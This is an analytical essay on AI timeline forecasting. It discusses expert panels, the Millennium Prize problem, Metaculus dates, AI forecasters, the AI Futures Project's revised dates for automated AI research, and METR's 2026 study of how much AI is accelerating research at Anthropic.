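Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* raises the possibility that people also doubt that benchmarks lead to AGI at all. Some panelists' comments fit this. One expert wrote that every job looks easy to people who aren't doing it, and another expected bottlenecks that would show up only once AI had sped up everything around them.

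The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale on which 7 is the technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. These changes are modest. If panelists relied heavily on benchmarks, the surprises of 2025 and early 2026 should have changed their long-range views a good deal. They may have doubted the benchmarks, or people may just be slow to change their minds. The institute had not yet repeated its AGI question.

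All three readings probably explain part of the date. The time-horizon forecasts are the clearest evidence of an expected slowdown, because they predict the benchmark itself and don't depend on how AGI is defined. But someone who thinks long software tasks are weak evidence about the work of a lawyer or a manager would not move their forecast from 2050 to 2030 just because the missing doublings were added back.

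### A Millennium Prize problem

The panel's second wave, in August and September 2025, included a question on when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before AI systems became serious candidates.

| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 for solving an open problem of this kind |
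| LEAP experts, 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 |
| Leading human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% within 2026 |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that a quarter of the experts put the probability by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Many of the optimists cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Sceptics cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

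Base rates gave little guidance because they depended on how people counted. One solution in 25 years implies about an 18% chance that anyone will solve another problem in the next five. The superforecaster Dan Mayland estimated that the seven problems had been around for about 100 years on average, and one solution in 700 problem-years implies only about a 4% chance that any of the remaining six will be solved in five years. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland, who is also a co-author of the LEAP paper, gave 40% by 2030, about twice the panel's median, and said Hassabis's statement influenced him most.

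In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That was 20 months after Hassabis's statement, so he was nearly right about the date, though a competitor made the claim. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said that results without such a proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

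Todd wrote that the Navier–Stokes result had not been formally validated by late October, and he thought validation could take several years. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. This process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one prize problem solved earlier.

The panel's question resolves on the Clay Institute's decision, and under the institute's two-year rule a proof from September 2026 can't count by the end of 2027, even if it is correct. Mayland had noticed the rule and gave only 2% for that date. If the institute takes as long to decide on this proof as it did on the Poincaré conjecture, the proof will also miss the 2030 deadline. A panelist who gave 10% by 2030 could then earn a good Brier score even though AI had solved the problem within about a year of her forecast.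 AI Impacts asked researchers about capability, with no such rule, so a correct proof would count against their forecast immediately.

### A Metaculus date that moved later

While benchmark scores exceeded the panel's forecasts, the median Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" moved later, from April 2027 at one point to August 2028 by July 2026. The resolution criteria suggest reasons for this shift other than growing pessimism about AI, which the question's name alone might suggest.

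The question requires a single system to do four things. It must pass a conversation test like the one for the silver Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest, and correctly answer 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns. It must also match a 75th-percentile student's score on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

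These tests suit today's systems badly, though they looked like a reasonable sample of general ability when Metaculus chose them. A large language model has probably been trained on far more than ten SAT exams, and the Loebner contest last ran in 2019. Someone would have to build or train a system for the purpose and run all four tests, and AI companies have little reason to do so. The date may depend more on whether anyone tries than on whether AI could succeed, as with Angry Birds in the 2016 survey.

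The median can also move later without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 25% chance of arriving by July 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by December 2029. If July 2026 passes without it, she has to drop the first 25% and rescale the rest. Her new median is the date by which she originally gave a 62.5% chance, which is August 2028, halfway between the last two dates. These numbers are invented to match the actual shift, but the effect applies to any open question. A later median shows that forecasters have become more pessimistic only if it is also later than the date their old forecast implied, given that the milestone had not yet arrived.

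### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too. Most combine an ordinary language model with a program that guides it through searching for and weighing evidence. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares their accuracy with a score that superforecasters set in 2024. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably matched the score. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

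Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the AI systems answer different questions from the ones superforecasters answered in 2024. It also objects that, with so many systems entering, one may pass the mark by luck. The Metaculus Cup avoids the first problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that AI was now close to the best human forecasters, which he had denied a year earlier. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

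Very little of this evidence concerns distant dates. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, but the long-range ones are still open. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster spent five minutes on whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040 and gave a 7% chance, which nobody can score until then. Developers can test a system on past events by giving it only information from before they happened, but recent text in its training data may reveal the outcomes.

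These systems, like people, have underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's researchers whether telling an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress would help. They replied that the forecaster just raises its estimates on every AI question, without working out what fast progress would imply for each one.

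## Revised dates for automated AI research, December 2025 to November 2026

The panel has given only one AGI date so far, but the AI Futures Project publishes new dates every few months and explains why they changed. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it moved its dates later once and then earlier three times.

| Median date for the automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
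| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

At this milestone, a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The November forecast isn't in the table because it is for a different milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. That should normally come later, since research takes more than coding.

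### A new model, then faster coding agents

The December dates came with the AI Futures Model, which replaced the model that titotal had criticised. The new model simulates the automation of coding, then of "research taste" (judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret them), and then an intelligence explosion. Lifland's median was 2030 for *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder with the old model, and early 2032 for the automated coder with the new one, even though the automated coder is a slightly easier milestone. The later date is only weak evidence that AI progress had slowed, because the method had changed.

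By April both forecasters had moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute this mainly to METR's task time horizon, which was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

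A plain extrapolation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. The best 80% time horizon on METR's chart that April was 1.5 hours, and a year of work is about 2,000 hours. His old inputs imply 12 doublings of 5.5 months, or 66 months. His new ones imply 10.4 doublings of 4 months, or about 42. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 24 months saved come from the faster doubling, depending on which change one makes first. (His actual dates were earlier than this because his model lets growth speed up.)

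The group also considered that some researchers at AI companies kept predicting automated research sooner than it did. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that if nobody at these companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some do expect one has to count as evidence for it. The logic is sound, but the evidence may be very weak, because AI companies probably employ a few optimists whether or not the milestone is near.

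### Dating the automated coder from uplift and revenue

Nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would have to handle, or whether growth in the time horizon will keep accelerating. In August the group therefore added two other ways to estimate when the milestone will be reached.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* focuses mainly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one. When uplift rises from 1.5 to 9, this quantity rises from 0.5 to 8, which is four doublings. If it doubles every five months, the rise takes 20 months.

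Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, uplift minus one would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028 for the automated coder. The table varies the starting uplift and the doubling time, and keeps the automated coder's uplift at 20.

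| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

All three starting values have some support. A METR experiment measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave answers that averaged 4.

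The same surveys had shown an uplift of only 1.25 seven months earlier. If the survey results are taken literally, uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model that staff were rating, was above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further to five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

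Kokotajlo defends the surveys by arguing that a constant exaggeration doesn't affect the growth rate. If staff always report three times the true gain, the reported gain still doubles as fast as the true one. But the exaggeration may have grown as people became excited about the new model. If staff were accurate at first and later reported three times the true gain, the true gain rose from 0.25 to 1, only two doublings in seven months.

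Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also doubts the size of the reported uplift, because METR has found that engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey showed little about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed.

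The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the automated coder milestone, then extrapolate when revenue will reach that level. Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year at the end of July, and the forecasters expected it to grow five- to sevenfold a year. If it grew sixfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in about 18 months, and raising the threshold to $2 trillion would add less than five months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of doing research.

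Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates. He had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied. But he chose all the inputs himself, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland used the same three methods, and his date was more than two years away from Kokotajlo's. Lifland had moved his date later to allow for undiscovered faults in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030.

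### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the study at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and internal analyses, and held about 15 interviews.

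Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on this index had grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it also allows for doubt about what the index measures.

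METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, so the speed-up had another cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but stressed that this was very uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly helped human researchers and did little on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

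Before METR's study, Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of the unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

In informal polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

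Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also promises the company's own analysis within weeks.

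### From METR's estimate to a date in 2027

Five days after METR's study appeared, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at 1.7 times its historical rate. This figure follows from METR's numbers. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives 1.72. The result depends heavily on both inputs.

| Total pace | If AI causes 50% of the speed-up | If AI causes 80% of the speed-up |
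|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 times | 2 | 2.6 |

The top row is roughly what some people already expected. Greenblatt, for instance, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. But in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

Making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making engineering 1.7 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on how much AI helps AI companies, estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The effect is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only part of progress.

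By the same reasoning, if 70% of normal progress comes from algorithms and AI speeds up only this part, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithmic progress to run at twice its normal rate (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 = 1.7). If limited computing power means that doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, AI must help as much as quadrupling the research staff would. On the same assumptions, the 12-fold productivity from the Slack polls would make overall progress 2.7 times as fast, well above METR's central estimate.

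Lifland and colleagues considered whether their model had missed this because of wrong inputs or faults in its structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their calculations implies that each extra point on the ECI has recently added more to the speed of research than earlier points did, which may help explain the miss.

They then dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

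| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

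The last method discards the model's existing simulation runs that don't match METR's estimate. Very few runs were left, and they reached the milestone soon because their capabilities grew fast. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because the runs that met both requirements had been growing less steeply.

After weighing these results, all the authors thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' individual estimates of the chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

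Lifland changed his mind the most. Linear interpolation between his August figures gives about an 18% chance of the easier milestone, the automated coder, by the end of 2027. In November he gave the harder milestone more than a 50% chance by then. To move that far by Bayes' rule, he must have thought the new evidence was at least four and a half times as likely if the milestone would arrive by the end of 2027 as if it would not.

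METR's result was unlikely under the August model, which could also have been a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose a forecaster gives a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4% chance, and thinks METR would report one 50% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not. After the report, her probability should be about 29%. Someone who ends up much higher must trust METR more than this or trust the August model less. Lifland and colleagues had reason to trust their model less, since they had just found that it might have a fault they couldn't identify. But most of the methods in the table start from the same Anthropic data, so their agreement adds less support than five separate studies would.

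### Behind AI 2027 and five months ahead of it

In August the group estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace of *AI 2027*, up from 65% in its first grading. In November it estimated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario, at a level the scenario reaches in about April 2027. Both estimates can be right because the percentages compare growth since the scenario's publication across many measures, including benchmarks, revenue and computing power, while the November estimate compares only the level of research speed-up at one company.

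For example, suppose the scenario predicted that a benchmark score would rise from 20 to 60 by November 2026, but the score reached only 50. It rose at 75% of the predicted pace. If research is already as fast as the scenario predicted for April 2027, AI systems are helping researchers more at a given score than the scenario predicted.

The reversal is still striking because uplift had been one of the scenario's least accurate predictions. As a critic pointed out on Second Thoughts, uplift had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace in the first grading. But the November estimate used a different method, which infers uplift from benchmark growth, so the change of method may explain some of the apparent jump.

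### Objections to the 2027 date

Before METR's study, sceptics could point to public benchmarks. In May 2026, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cited a chart by the technologist Ramez Naam that showed Claude Mythos Preview close to the existing trend on the ECI. The argument is that the index should have started rising faster if AI were greatly accelerating research. Zvi concedes that public models alone are consistent with a one-off jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

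They might not rule it out for the industry as a whole. METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the industry's best score keeps rising at its old rate of 15 points a year, and Anthropic starts 10 points behind and catches up within a year, Anthropic gains 25 points, or 1.67 times the industry's rate. Catching up doesn't explain what Anthropic's staff say about AI's help, but it could account for part of the measured acceleration.

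Marcus also thinks people read too much into METR's time-horizon chart. He considers 50% success a low bar and points out that the tasks are all in software. A model with a 16-hour horizon might still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. He also argues that added tools, such as programs that run and check code, probably account for much of the recent gains, and that such methods work best where answers can be checked.

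How companies achieved the gains matters little for a date, as long as they can keep achieving them. A superhuman AI researcher also doesn't need to understand films. The point about checking is more serious. METR raised it about its own study, and Anthropic's index also favours tasks whose results a computer can verify. It can take months to find out whether a line of research was a good choice. If AI improves more slowly at making such choices than at well-specified tasks, a forecast based on those tasks will give too early a date for a milestone that includes research taste.

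The redactions are the main obstacle to settling these questions. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about parts of the evidence. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may welcome news of rapid progress. METR, however, takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

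Critics may get better evidence from a separate arrangement between Anthropic and METR, an outside evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can dispute these in public.

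Many organisations outside the laboratories change slowly, as Brooks argues, and this would delay the effects of automated research on the economy. It would do little to delay the research itself, because an AI company can start using a better model the day training finishes. Physical limits could matter sooner, since experiments need chips and data centres take time to build. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

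Zvi barely changed his dates. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a doubled pace all along, and he notes that six weeks earlier, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. In his view, anyone who made a large update in November had been making a mistake before then. This is partly fair, but a company's claim about its own progress deserves less weight than the same claim from outsiders who have seen the data. Zvi also accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom he quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

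### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI had aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had done so. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. The planning fallacy would suggest a late finish, but OpenAI was on time by its own definition and measurements. A stricter definition might have required less supervision, since people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

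OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it. Companies usually set earlier dates than outsiders do, but the AI Futures Project expects what is probably a harder milestone before then. Either OpenAI has set a cautious date, or the AI Futures Project's date is too early. The two milestones may also be too different to compare usefully, because OpenAI's researcher could count as automated without being better than the best human teams.

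### Scoring a forecast that assumes no slowdown

Until August, the members of the AI Futures Project had not decided whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. They then chose to forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as technically feasible, and for the November dates they likewise assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. A month after the August update, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as The Indian Express reports, but President Trump and the head of the chip company Nvidia did not.

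Suppose the leading company pauses training for four months in 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2028. One judge could call the forecast of 2027 wrong, another could discard it because its condition failed, and a third could subtract the four months, get October 2027, and call it correct. Subtracting the full pause probably gives too early a date, since staff can keep planning experiments and other companies may not pause. The forecast's condition would need to specify the length of a pause and the number of companies pausing.

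Throwing out forecasts when AI is slowed down also distorts the record, because people are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing fast. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes there is a 50% chance that the milestone would arrive by 2027 if nobody interfered. Suppose also that alarmed governments slow AI down before the milestone arrives in half of the futures where it would have arrived, and in none of the others. Throwing out the futures with a slowdown leaves three-quarters of the total, and the milestone arrives in a third of those. Her forecasts would look too aggressive even though she was right about the technology.

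Lifland and colleagues argue that the industry should pause, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If the industry does pause, nobody will be able to check the 2027 date directly. Others could still check the speed-up measured before the pause, provided that Anthropic shares more of the data.
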